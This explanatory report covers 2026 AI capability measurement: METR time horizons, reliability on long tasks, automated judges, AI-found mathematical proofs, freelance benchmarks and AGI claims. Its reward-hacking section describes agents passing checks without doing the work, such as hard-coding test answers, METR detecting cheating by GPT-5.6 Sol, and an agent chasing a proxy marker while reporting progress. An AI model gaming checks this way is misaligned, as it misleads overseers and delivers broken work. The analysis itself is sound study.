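METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observed that agents in early 2025 had more trouble stringing actions together than carrying out individual actions. METR therefore compares models by their time horizon, which is the length of task they complete at a stated success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person needs to do the task.

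According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. It sets each task's length at the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that takes one person two hours and another eight counts as four hours long. An agent attempts each task six times, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.

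For each model, METR fits a logistic curve of success against the logarithm of task length. One way to write it is

*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*H*)^*b*)

where *t* is the human time, *H* is the 50% horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the length at which *P* equals 0.8, which works out as *H* / 4^(1/*b*). With *H* at 4 hours and *b* at 1, for example, the model completes 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks.

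The task set that METR used until autumn 2026 contains 228 self-contained tasks, nearly all about software. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, only 31 take people eight hours or more, and METR has timed people on just five of those and estimated the length of the rest. Timing people on long tasks is expensive and awkward, and the original study counted anyone who had not finished after eight hours as having failed, as *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks* points out.

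### The newest figures and the trend

The shortage of long tasks matters more with each new model. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In the same month, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the task set as nearly saturated. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview then reached "at least 16 hours", and that only five of the 228 tasks are that long. The figures for the older models below come from *Time Horizon 1.1*.

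| Model | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| o3 (2025) | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (2026) | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

METR responded with a new set that includes much longer tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks in this set that take a person about a working week. Most of the human completion times in the new set are again estimates.

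METR first found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Its 228-task set gave a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023, and the November update puts it at about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth in a year. Starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February, that rate predicts about 46 hours for a model released in September, close to Astra's horizon of a working week. In January, Cotra, who works at METR, guessed that the record at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours and gave a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40.

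The growth rate is more certain than any single time horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's testers were unusually fast or slow. METR also leaves people who failed a task out of its averages. Counting them would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%, because tasks that some experts fail are harder than they appear from the successful times alone.

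Three years of full-time work is about 6,000 hours. A 40-hour horizon in September 2026 would have to double just over seven times to reach that length. This would take until late 2028 if each doubling took 3.6 months, or until the end of 2030 at the older rate of seven months. If the starting horizon were wrong by a factor of 2.3, the 2028 date would move by only about four months, so the result depends mainly on whether the rate holds. *METR Time Horizons*, an online analysis, expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing budgets and could no longer expand so quickly. The November figures don't show a slowdown yet. Even if the trend continued to 2028, a model would have a 50% chance of success on tasks like METR's, and searching for a treatment is very different from those tasks.

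### Why the 80% horizon is so short

In 2025, Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, proposed a simple explanation of METR's early results. An agent may have the same chance of failing for each minute the task would take a human, just as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. Its success rate would then have a half-life. If it completed half of all 12-hour tasks, it would complete a quarter of 24-hour tasks and an eighth of 36-hour tasks. Its chance of completing a task of length *t* would be *P*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*H*), where *H* is the half-life, or 50% horizon. The 80% horizon would therefore always be about 32% of the 50% horizon.

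METR estimates that Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, whereas the half-life model predicts an 80% horizon of about 3.9 hours. METR's estimates reflect its March 2026 correction of a curve-fitting mistake. The original estimates were even further apart, at 14.5 hours and 63 minutes. GPT-5 shows a smaller gap in the same direction. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's first estimates for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, where the half-life model would predict 44 minutes at 80%.

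If *b* is 0.6, METR's logistic curve is much flatter than Ord's and gives an 80% horizon of about 71 minutes for Opus 4.6.

| Human time | Success at a constant failure rate | Success on the logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 99% | 91% |
| 1 hour | 94% | 82% |
| 4 hours | 79% | 66% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 48 hours | 6% | 30% |

Opus 4.6 therefore fails more short tasks than a constant failure rate would predict, and probably completes more long ones. The most likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ a lot in difficulty for a model. METR reports that on tasks taking people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. Its results varied from run to run only on the rest. If length were all that mattered, GPT-5 would have succeeded about half the time on every one of these tasks.

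A small change to Ord's model reproduces the figures for Opus 4.6. Suppose that Opus 4.6 cannot do 16% of tasks, whatever their length, and that it fails at a constant rate on the others, with a half-life of 16 hours. Its 50% horizon is then 12 hours and its 80% horizon 68 minutes. If its developer halved the share of impossible tasks to 8%, the 80% horizon would nearly triple, to 3.2 hours, while the 50% horizon would rise only to 14 hours. So an employer who needs reliable work may gain more from a model with fewer missing skills than from one with a longer half-life.

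Other explanations also fit. An agent might usually go wrong early, for instance by misreading the instructions, and work steadily if it gets past that point. Some of the "impossible" tasks may be broken. The estimates are also uncertain. If the true 50% horizon were at the bottom of its confidence interval, 5.3 hours, the half-life model would predict an 80% horizon of about 100 minutes, which is not so far from 70 minutes.

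The shape of METR's curve may also be part of the problem. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refits the data for 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. In the new fit, difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold improvements. A few extra successes or failures can also greatly shift an 80% horizon that falls in this flat stretch, as GPT-5's does.

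People also fail long tasks more often than short ones, so a success rate that falls with task length doesn't in itself put models at a disadvantage. In the online discussion *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, one participant argues that success now falls about as slowly with length for Claude 4.5 as it does for people, while admitting that the trend is noisy. If so, a model that did better than people on one-hour tasks would not fall behind merely because the tasks got longer. It is hard to be confident of this because so few people have been timed on long tasks.

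### What a horizon leaves out

A time horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long an agent can keep going, so Luna doesn't have a horizon of several months just because it has been running the shop in San Francisco since April. When agents complete METR's tasks, they are typically several times faster than people, partly because they often write a program in one go instead of building it up by trial and error.

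An eight-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a model can do an employee's eight-hour day. METR's testers start each task without prior context, like a new contractor. Someone who has worked on the same program for years might need twenty minutes for a repair that takes a newcomer two hours. METR also gives clear instructions and scores most results automatically, whereas ordinary jobs involve colleagues, changing requests and results that no program can score. It found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of running tests on it. METR thinks horizons probably differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. On freelance projects, success doesn't fall at all as human working time increases.

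People often overlook these qualifications. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes engineers and businesspeople sharing screenshots of the chart as a sign that models may soon replace much of the world's office staff. By November 2026, better data on real work were available, at least for AI research. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help.

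Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that METR's chart badly overstates what agents can do. At 80% success, the time horizon on real tasks is about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's results are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

Some of this gap comes from how the comparison was made. Naam compared the companies' figures with horizons inferred from the models' scores on a general index of AI capability, not with horizons METR had measured for the same models. Also, if the companies count the time their own staff would need, each task is counted as shorter than it would be for METR's newcomers, so the same agent gets a shorter horizon. These differences could account for a factor of several, but hardly for all of a factor of 33.

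Agents at OpenAI, like Opus 4.6, seem to fail many short tasks for reasons other than length. If an agent succeeds on 46% of tasks of about three hours, as in OpenAI's numbers, a constant failure rate would put its 80% horizon at about 52 minutes rather than 16. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models met the standard for an employee on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI.

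### What goes wrong over several days

Some work lasts for days without being very long in METR's sense. Training a large model can take weeks, and someone has to keep checking that it is going well. According to Udinmwen, agents succeed at 79% of such checks but only 25% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models. Each check is short, and an agent that misses a problem in one may still catch it in the next. In a complex program, later parts depend on earlier ones, so a bad early decision can spoil days of later work.

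METR's example of a truly long task is debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes new faults that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. An agent that reintroduces bugs it has already fixed, or keeps a wrong belief it formed early, will do badly at such work.

A wrong belief does more harm than a one-off slip, and a calculation that assumes a 1% chance of error per step doesn't capture this. Suppose an agent looking for a treatment swaps the labels of the treated and untreated cells on Monday morning. Its calculations for the rest of the week may all be correct, and each will pass a check against the mislabelled data. By Friday it has a week of consistent results that support the wrong conclusion. To find the mistake, it has to question the labels that every later step relied on.

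Long runs are much easier to keep on course when the work can be checked against an outside standard. In April 2026, METR reported early results from MirrorCode, a test in which agents completed some coding tasks that would take people weeks, including rewriting a program of 16,000 lines. The agent's version has to match the original program, so a mistake from the first day shows up as soon as the two behave differently. This check isn't available for work such as developing a new drug or building a new business, where there is no original to match.

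In ordinary research, people still do much of the correcting. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had achieved its goal of an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct it, set priorities and judge which results to pursue. A supervised intern can follow a wrong idea for a few days at most, but the agent in the three-year project has no supervisor, so it would have to stop regularly and question its own direction.

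### Whether a team of agents does better

A client could run several copies of an agent and keep the best result. If each copy had an independent 50% chance of success, four copies would give a 94% chance of at least one success. But the copies' failures are not independent. On tasks of about two hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on a third, always failed on a third and varied on the rest. If its chance on the varying third was 50%, one attempt would succeed on half of all the tasks, four attempts would raise that to 65%, and a thousand would raise it to 67%. Someone also has to recognise the successful attempt among the failures. Using different models would help more than adding copies, provided the models fail on different tasks.

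Dividing the work among agents is another possibility, though work that METR counts as one long task is hard to divide. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, rather than a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could each take one. A large team of agents can therefore do a great deal of separable work, such as screening published papers for possible drug targets, even if no agent has a long horizon. The debugging example is harder to divide because whoever takes the next fault needs to know what happened with the last one.

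Splitting a project among several agents can lower the chance of finishing it. On the logistic curve for Opus 4.6, the model completes 82% of one-hour tasks. If a 12-hour project consisted of twelve such tasks that all had to succeed, and their outcomes were independent, the team would finish about 9% of projects, compared with 50% for one agent working alone. The independence assumption is too pessimistic, because the parts of a project resemble each other and an agent that can do one part can often do the rest. Still, each handover adds a chance of misunderstanding, and the team may not notice that two correct parts don't fit together.

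Checking each piece greatly improves these odds. Suppose a second agent examines every piece, catches three-quarters of the failures and sends them back, and the second attempt always works. Each piece then succeeds about 95% of the time and the whole project about 57%. In practice, some second attempts would fail if the agent lacked the necessary skill. A checker that is a copy of the worker is also likely to share its blind spots, so it might catch an arithmetic slip but accept the same mistaken idea about why the cells died.

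## Judging whether the work is good

A second agent can catch bad work only if it can tell good work from bad. An agent that spends three years alone on a project has to make this judgement constantly, since no client is there to send back a careless analysis. If it can't judge its own work, it can't tell which of two drafts to keep, whether to try again or when the job is finished.

This ability is much easier to train for some kinds of work than for others. If software can check the answers, a developer can train a model on its own successful attempts without anyone having to read them, as with the self-generated puzzles described earlier. This is a form of reinforcement learning. No software can reliably grade a logo or a business plan, so a person has to judge each attempt.

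A reliable check also makes it useful to run many agents at once. Suppose 10,000 agents each have a one-in-1,000 chance of solving a problem, so about ten succeed. A perfect checker would return only those ten answers, but one that also accepts 1% of the failures would return about 110, roughly 100 of them wrong. An employer who picked one of these at random would have about a 9% chance of getting a correct answer. A developer who trained the model on all 110 would mostly be teaching it to produce wrong answers that pass the check.

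### Ten thousand agents on one problem

Mathematics comes closest to having a perfect checker. Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a programming language whose software checks that each step follows from the definitions and earlier results. Yates (2026) notes in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that this is far stricter than asking another language model whether an argument looks convincing.

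In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its agents had solved a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Nobody had known whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) shows that they do when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The solution is a vortex that spirals inward and stretches, speeding up as its core shrinks, while its energy stays finite. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write it in Lean and check it.

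People at OpenAI made several of the decisions. They set agents to work on all the open Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each, because they had heard a rumour that someone had solved two of them. They asked some groups to prove that fluids always stay smooth and others to prove the opposite. When about 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without friction, the staff judged Navier–Stokes the most promising target. They moved agents to it from other problems and gave them the new solution to build on. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect each group's best ideas and share them with the others.

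The agents also relied on earlier human work. As Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had found a way to combine infinitely many well-behaved flows into one that reaches infinite speed. Their method needed an outside force that wasn't smooth, and the remaining step was to make that force smooth.

Credit is also disputed. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had solved closely related problems with the help of several AI models, including OpenAI's. Buckmaster appeared to suggest that OpenAI had benefited from that work. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the work, but cannot rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

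This doesn't make the proof less new, since human mathematicians also build on others' methods and hear rumours. Chen and colleagues treated revolutionary discoveries as the highest tier of evidence for general intelligence, and this proof is a strong candidate. But people decided which problem was worth the computing cost, which Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI puts at several million dollars. An agent working alone would have to make that kind of decision itself.

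### An algorithm found without human input

In October 2026, AI models made a discovery in computer science with less direction from people. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of finding out whether any setting of a set of switches meets every condition on a list. Each condition involves three switches, for example "switch 1 is on, or switch 4 is off, or switch 7 is on".

Trying every setting of *n* switches takes up to 2^*n* attempts, so each extra switch doubles the work. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, that no algorithm can avoid this kind of growth, although a faster one might double the work only with every tenth or hundredth extra switch. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic counted more than 800 papers that assume the hypothesis or a stronger version.

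The hypothesis turned out to be false. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core of a faster algorithm on October 16, writing 14 million tokens "with no human input". OpenAI's model found one the same day. In both papers, the running time is at most about

2^(*c* · *n* · log log *n* / √log *n*)

where *c* is a constant. The fraction log log *n* / √log *n* shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so the work eventually grows more slowly than the hypothesis allows.

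This fraction shrinks extremely slowly. With logarithms to base 2 and *c* set to 1, it is still 1 at 65,536 switches, so the algorithm guarantees no saving over trying every setting. It falls to one-half only at 2^256 switches, a number with 78 digits. Lean can check that such a result is true, but not whether it is useful. The algorithm matters because of what it proves about computation, and it would not directly help a client who wanted a faster way to schedule deliveries.

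Anthropic's researchers helped improve the presentation after Claude found the algorithm. According to a Science report that Novaknown cites, OpenAI's first version was "completely unreadable", and a team spent ten days rewriting it. Impagliazzo and Paturi had also identified the question decades earlier, and its importance was obvious because hundreds of papers depended on it.

People can also contribute in less obvious ways. Anthropic describes how Jarred Sumner, a staff member who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased Claude model to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture with major consequences for the study of prime numbers. After Claude tried 650 ideas and none worked, Sumner told it to try again. Claude then spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, which ran thousands of numerical checks and reviewed one another's work. They found a new lower bound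 in the same area of mathematics, though not a proof of the hypothesis.

Sumner left the mathematical choices to Claude and mostly sent messages such as "keep going". But continuing after 650 failures was a judgment about the quality of the work, and a person made it. An agent working alone would have had to decide whether the failures meant it was close to an answer or wasting its time.

### Correct proofs that nobody understands

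In November 2026, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean code. People normally need months to check a major proof (Yates, 2026, *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*), but the communities that maintain Lean and Mathlib, its shared library of mathematics, certified this one in a day.

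Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, lists four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted for such cases:

- Does the formal statement match the informal one?
- Does the code compile?
- Does it prove the stated theorem?
- Does it exploit a bug in Lean?

Software can do most of the work on the last three, but someone has to read the formal statement and decide whether it matches what mathematicians mean. For the 3-SAT result, for example, OpenAI's Lean proof covers a slightly slower algorithm than the one in its paper. The slower algorithm also refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so the main conclusion stands, but Lean could not have detected the difference.

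A correct proof may also explain very little, and Lean checks only correctness. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a written version of the Riemann proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes Buzzard's remark that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". McBurnett also quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who wants his field to care less about who proves a result first and more about explaining it and finding its "right proof rather than its first proof".

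Some AI proofs are easier to follow. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have already worked through an AI proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement than the Riemann hypothesis.

### Freelance work and human judges

Most paid work has no equivalent of Lean. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 240 real projects, including architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis. Each project comes with the client's brief, any input files and the work a professional delivered. Half the projects took the professional more than 11.5 hours, and a few took over 100.

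Three people compare the agent's work with the professional's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least equally good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards.

The best automation rate rose from 2.5% (6 projects) in October 2025 to 15.8% (38 projects) in July 2026. Claude Fable 5 ranks first on the test's public ranking, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, followed by Claude Opus 4.8 with 8.3% and GPT-5.5 with 6.3%. Import AI (2026) gives Fable 5's score as 16.1%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that this earlier figure covered only 218 projects because the US government had restricted access to the model before the testers could finish.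 All these results predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so the current rate may well be higher.

Better models probably explain only part of the rise. The first agents had a budget of at most $30 per project, while the newer ones had a better harness and a budget of $50, or $150 for the more expensive Fable 5. Agents may also be completing the cheaper projects. Manus, the best agent in 2025, completed work worth $1,720 out of a total of $143,991, or 1.2% of the value. That is about half its automation rate, which counts projects rather than money.

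The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* shows some of the newer work, including a project for a client who wanted an engagement ring redesigned with a marquise-cut stone (a pointed oval) instead of the rectangular one. The client asked for a 3D model and realistic pictures in rose and yellow gold. Fable 5's ring was much better than those made by earlier AI models, but the prongs holding the stone were crude and rounded, and a client would not have accepted it as finished.

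In another project, the agent had to turn a scanned plan, photographs and measurements into a floor plan and pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures. A homeowner who looked only at the picture might not have noticed a problem until the builder needed the dimensions.

Unlike on METR's software tasks, the models' success rate stayed flat or rose slightly as the time the professional had needed increased. The models still can't do some work that a professional does quickly, such as transcribing music or testing a fast-moving game, while they can finish some digital art or programming in minutes that would take a person hours. But no model had more than 38 successes across all task lengths, so there could be a modest decline that the results don't show.

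Mazeika and colleagues report that the human judges agreed with one another 94.4% of the time. This is weak evidence that people can recognise good work consistently, because nearly all the work in the first round was bad. Two judges who each rejected a random 97.5% of projects would agree 95% of the time. At Fable 5's success rate, judges choosing at random would agree only 73% of the time, so agreement near 94% on its work would be much stronger evidence.

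### Automated judges and critics

Human judging is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an automated judge, an agent that opens the files and decides whether a client would accept the work. Its designers adjusted its strictness until its overall acceptance rate on four earlier models matched that of the human judges, then tried it on two newer models.

| Model | Human judges' acceptance rate | Automated judge's acceptance rate | Overestimate |
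|---|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models, combined | 3.3% | about 3% | none |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 2.9 times |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 2.3 times |

GPT-5.5's acceptance rates mean that people accepted 15 of its 240 projects, while the automated judge accepted 43. At least 28 of the judge's acceptances, or about two-thirds, must have been wrong. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could help a developer choose the better of two models. But an agent that relied on it would hand in a lot of unacceptable work.

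The Center for AI Safety thinks the judge fails because judging the work takes the same skills as doing it. To see that the bathroom picture was fake, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right program and inspect the shapes, and current agents are weak at operating such software.

Even an imperfect critic can be useful if it sends work back for improvement. In the newer tests, a second agent reviewed each piece of work as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised it until the critic approved it or the money ran out. The testers found this improved results, because agents tend to overrate their own work. They did not publish scores without the critic, so the size of the improvement is unclear. A critic can reliably catch a video that lasts eight seconds instead of eight minutes, a real failure in 2025, even if it can't tell whether the video is any good.

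OpenAI's GDPval also tests professional work, and experts from the relevant industry judge the results. Its tasks are mostly narrower than whole freelance projects and include writing, web research and administration. In 2025, Mazeika and colleagues described models as already near human parity on such tasks, though no agent could complete more than 2.5% of the freelance projects. OpenAI also built an automated grader, which agreed with the experts about five percentage points less often than they agreed with one another. OpenAI does not consider it a full substitute for them.

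FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, grades software changes by whether the project's maintainer would accept them into the code. This standard is stricter than passing automatic tests, because a maintainer may reject a working change that would make the program harder to maintain. Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score, 49.1%, in the comparison Anthropic published in November.

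### Reward hacking

Researchers call it reward hacking when a model satisfies a check without doing the task. For example, an agent that has to repair a calculator program might write code that recognises the test questions and returns the expected answers, so that the program passes every test but still doesn't work as a calculator.

Training can encourage this because it strengthens whatever behavior is rewarded. Suppose 2% of a model's attempts exploit a flaw in the check. On an easy task that the model solves honestly half the time, these exploits make up about 4% of rewarded attempts. On a hard task that it solves honestly only 0.5% of the time, they make up 80%, so training reinforces cheating more as tasks get harder.

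METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness. The cheating made the model's time horizon hard to measure, because the result depended heavily on how METR identified and counted cheating attempts. OpenAI had given METR access to the model's unedited reasoning, which may have made the cheating easier to detect.

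Developers can make cheating harder by hiding some of the tests from the model and having people inspect a sample of its work. These methods are harder to apply when an agent works alone for years, because it sets many of its own checks. An agent looking for a treatment for lung scarring might decide early to judge compounds by how much they reduce one marker of scarring in cells. It could then spend a year finding compounds that lower the marker without helping the lungs, and all its progress reports would look good.

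### Whether taste can be trained

Much of a researcher's or designer's value comes from taste, a sense of which work is good and which problems are worth the effort. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's prediction that the methods behind the proof will generalise to "anything you can definitely test". It is less clear whether they will work for taste, where feedback is subjective or slow.

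Subjective feedback is probably the easier problem, because a developer can buy it. The judges in the freelance test spent an average of 11.4 minutes on each piece of work, so a verdict from three judges took about 34 minutes of work. At $50 an hour, 100,000 such verdicts would cost about $2.9 million, which a company that spends several million dollars on one mathematical problem can afford. People also tend to judge work similarly. When the judges compared two AI-made pieces of work, with the option to call a tie, two judges chose opposite sides only 5.9% of the time.

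However, training on such verdicts would teach a model to satisfy someone who looks at the work for 11 minutes, and some faults take longer to notice. A bathroom design can please three judges and still have a door that hits the sink. The more a developer trains on quick opinions, the more the model may learn to hide such faults.

Money helps much less when feedback is slow. It may take years of trials to establish whether a drug target was a good choice, and by then thousands of other decisions have affected the result. If the drug fails, the agent cannot tell from that result alone which decision was wrong. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that can only be evaluated after a long wait, such as improving a website's position in search results, so even their test doesn't cover this kind of judgement.

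A developer could avoid the wait by training a model only on research published before 2010, asking it which ideas were most promising, and marking its answers by what happened afterwards. Within days, the model would get feedback on thousands of questions that usually take years to settle. But the record only shows what became of ideas that somebody pursued. A good idea that nobody funded would count as a bad one, and the model might learn to predict which ideas were fashionable rather than which were good.

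The way people learn judgement also gives some reason for optimism. A biologist may choose only ten major problems in her career, which is far too few to learn good judgement mainly from her own results. She must get much of it from teachers, colleagues and reading, and a language model has read far more than she has. Models may already have absorbed a lot of this judgement, and developers may not have found a good way to bring it out. However, *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* still counts finding important questions among the things people do better than AI.

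In mathematics, a developer might be able to make part of taste checkable. If a proof is illuminating, someone who has studied it should be able to prove related results that were previously too hard for them. The developer could give a weaker model the explanation of a proof, test whether the model can then prove new theorems in Lean, and reward explanations that help. The resulting explanations might help only language models, but mathematicians could check for this by reading a few of them.

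Choosing problems may be harder to train than explaining proofs, and it matters more as problems become easier to solve. Torres cites Quanta Magazine's report that OpenAI released 377 mathematical results in October 2026, most from a single prompt each. Mathematicians have spent centuries collecting questions they consider important, and a system can work through that list. A company with falling sales has no such list, and an agent will not help it by correctly answering the wrong question.

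## Does the technical framing improve the debate about economic impact?

Economic figures are a late and noisy sign of what AI can do, because they also depend on prices, laws, trust and the way companies organise their work. Testing models for missing abilities can therefore still be useful, even though most people who argue about AGI care more about jobs, wages and growth than about how few moves a model needs to learn a game.

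Suppose an AI system can keep a company's books as well as a good accountant. The company may still have a contract with an accounting firm, and the law may require a person to sign the accounts. Managers also have to trust the system with the bank details and reorganize the office around it before they save much money. Until then, the system's ability does not show up in national statistics.

One can roughly estimate AI's savings across the economy by multiplying three shares: the share of paid work AI can do, the share of that work employers give it, and the share of the cost it saves. For example, a broad system might be able to do 20% of all paid work but be used for only a twentieth of that, while a narrow system can do only 1% but is used for all of it. If both halve the cost of the work they do, each saves 0.5% of the total cost of paid work. Wider adoption alone could raise the broad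 system's savings twentyfold, but the narrow system would need new abilities to save more.

Researchers could tell a narrow system from a general one within weeks by giving both the same varied sample of jobs. If the narrow system failed because it forgot what clients had told it, they could identify memory as the bottleneck and test whether improving it helped. ARC Prize says researchers need an accurate signal to make progress. Revenue is a poor signal because it can rise while a system gets no better at unfamiliar problems.

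### The AGI claims of September 2026

The release of GPT-6 Astra is a good test of whether definitions of AGI help, because many people judged the same model within days. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified.

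In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman called AGI "this blurry thing" and predicted that either the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold". He was forecasting other people's opinions more than measuring the model. He did offer something like a criterion, which was whether a system can learn from its user and adapt to that person's needs. He considered it a detail whether the lessons are stored in the weights or in written notes.

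Accounts differ on whether Jensen Huang had a formal definition of AGI in mind. The AGI Society found none in his statement, while The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) reports that he used OpenAI's phrase "generally smarter than humans". That phrase is imprecise. Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation expert at the University of Sydney, asks which humans it refers to, what the system has to be smarter at, and which tools it may use. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) quotes her questions and a recent remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that AGI is an "irrelevant marketing term".

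Jensen Huang of Nvidia was less cautious, writing "AGI has arrived" on September 6 as he congratulated OpenAI. The Next Web points out that Nvidia had sold OpenAI the chips that trained Astra and had invested $30 billion in the company in February. Fortune's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* (2026) reports that he made a similar claim in March, when the podcaster Lex Fridman defined AGI as the ability to build a billion-dollar company. Steven Byrnes had chosen a similar task as an example of something AI was nowhere near doing. The shops, cafés and websites that agents have run since then support Byrnes's view.

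Huang's commercial interest is a reason to want evidence for his claim, though it doesn't make the claim false. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of AI companies, complained that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions". Fortune (2026) reported that financial markets did not react to the post. Investors may have disbelieved Huang, or already expected such models, or thought they could learn nothing about profits from the word "AGI". Any of these would explain the lack of reaction, so market reactions are an ambiguous sign of capability, even though markets respond within seconds.

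Marcus was more positive about the model itself. In *On Progress Toward AGI*, the forum user gleem quotes his first reaction, that Astra looked "pretty impressive". Another user, jack action, added a part of the quote that gleem had left out, where Marcus called the robustness of Astra's abilities the key question. Marcus also hoped to see Astra try ten tasks from a bet he had made with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage in December 2024. They include following the plot of a new film, mastering a new video game within hours and writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code. Marcus and Brundage agreed that success on eight of the ten would be strong evidence of generality.

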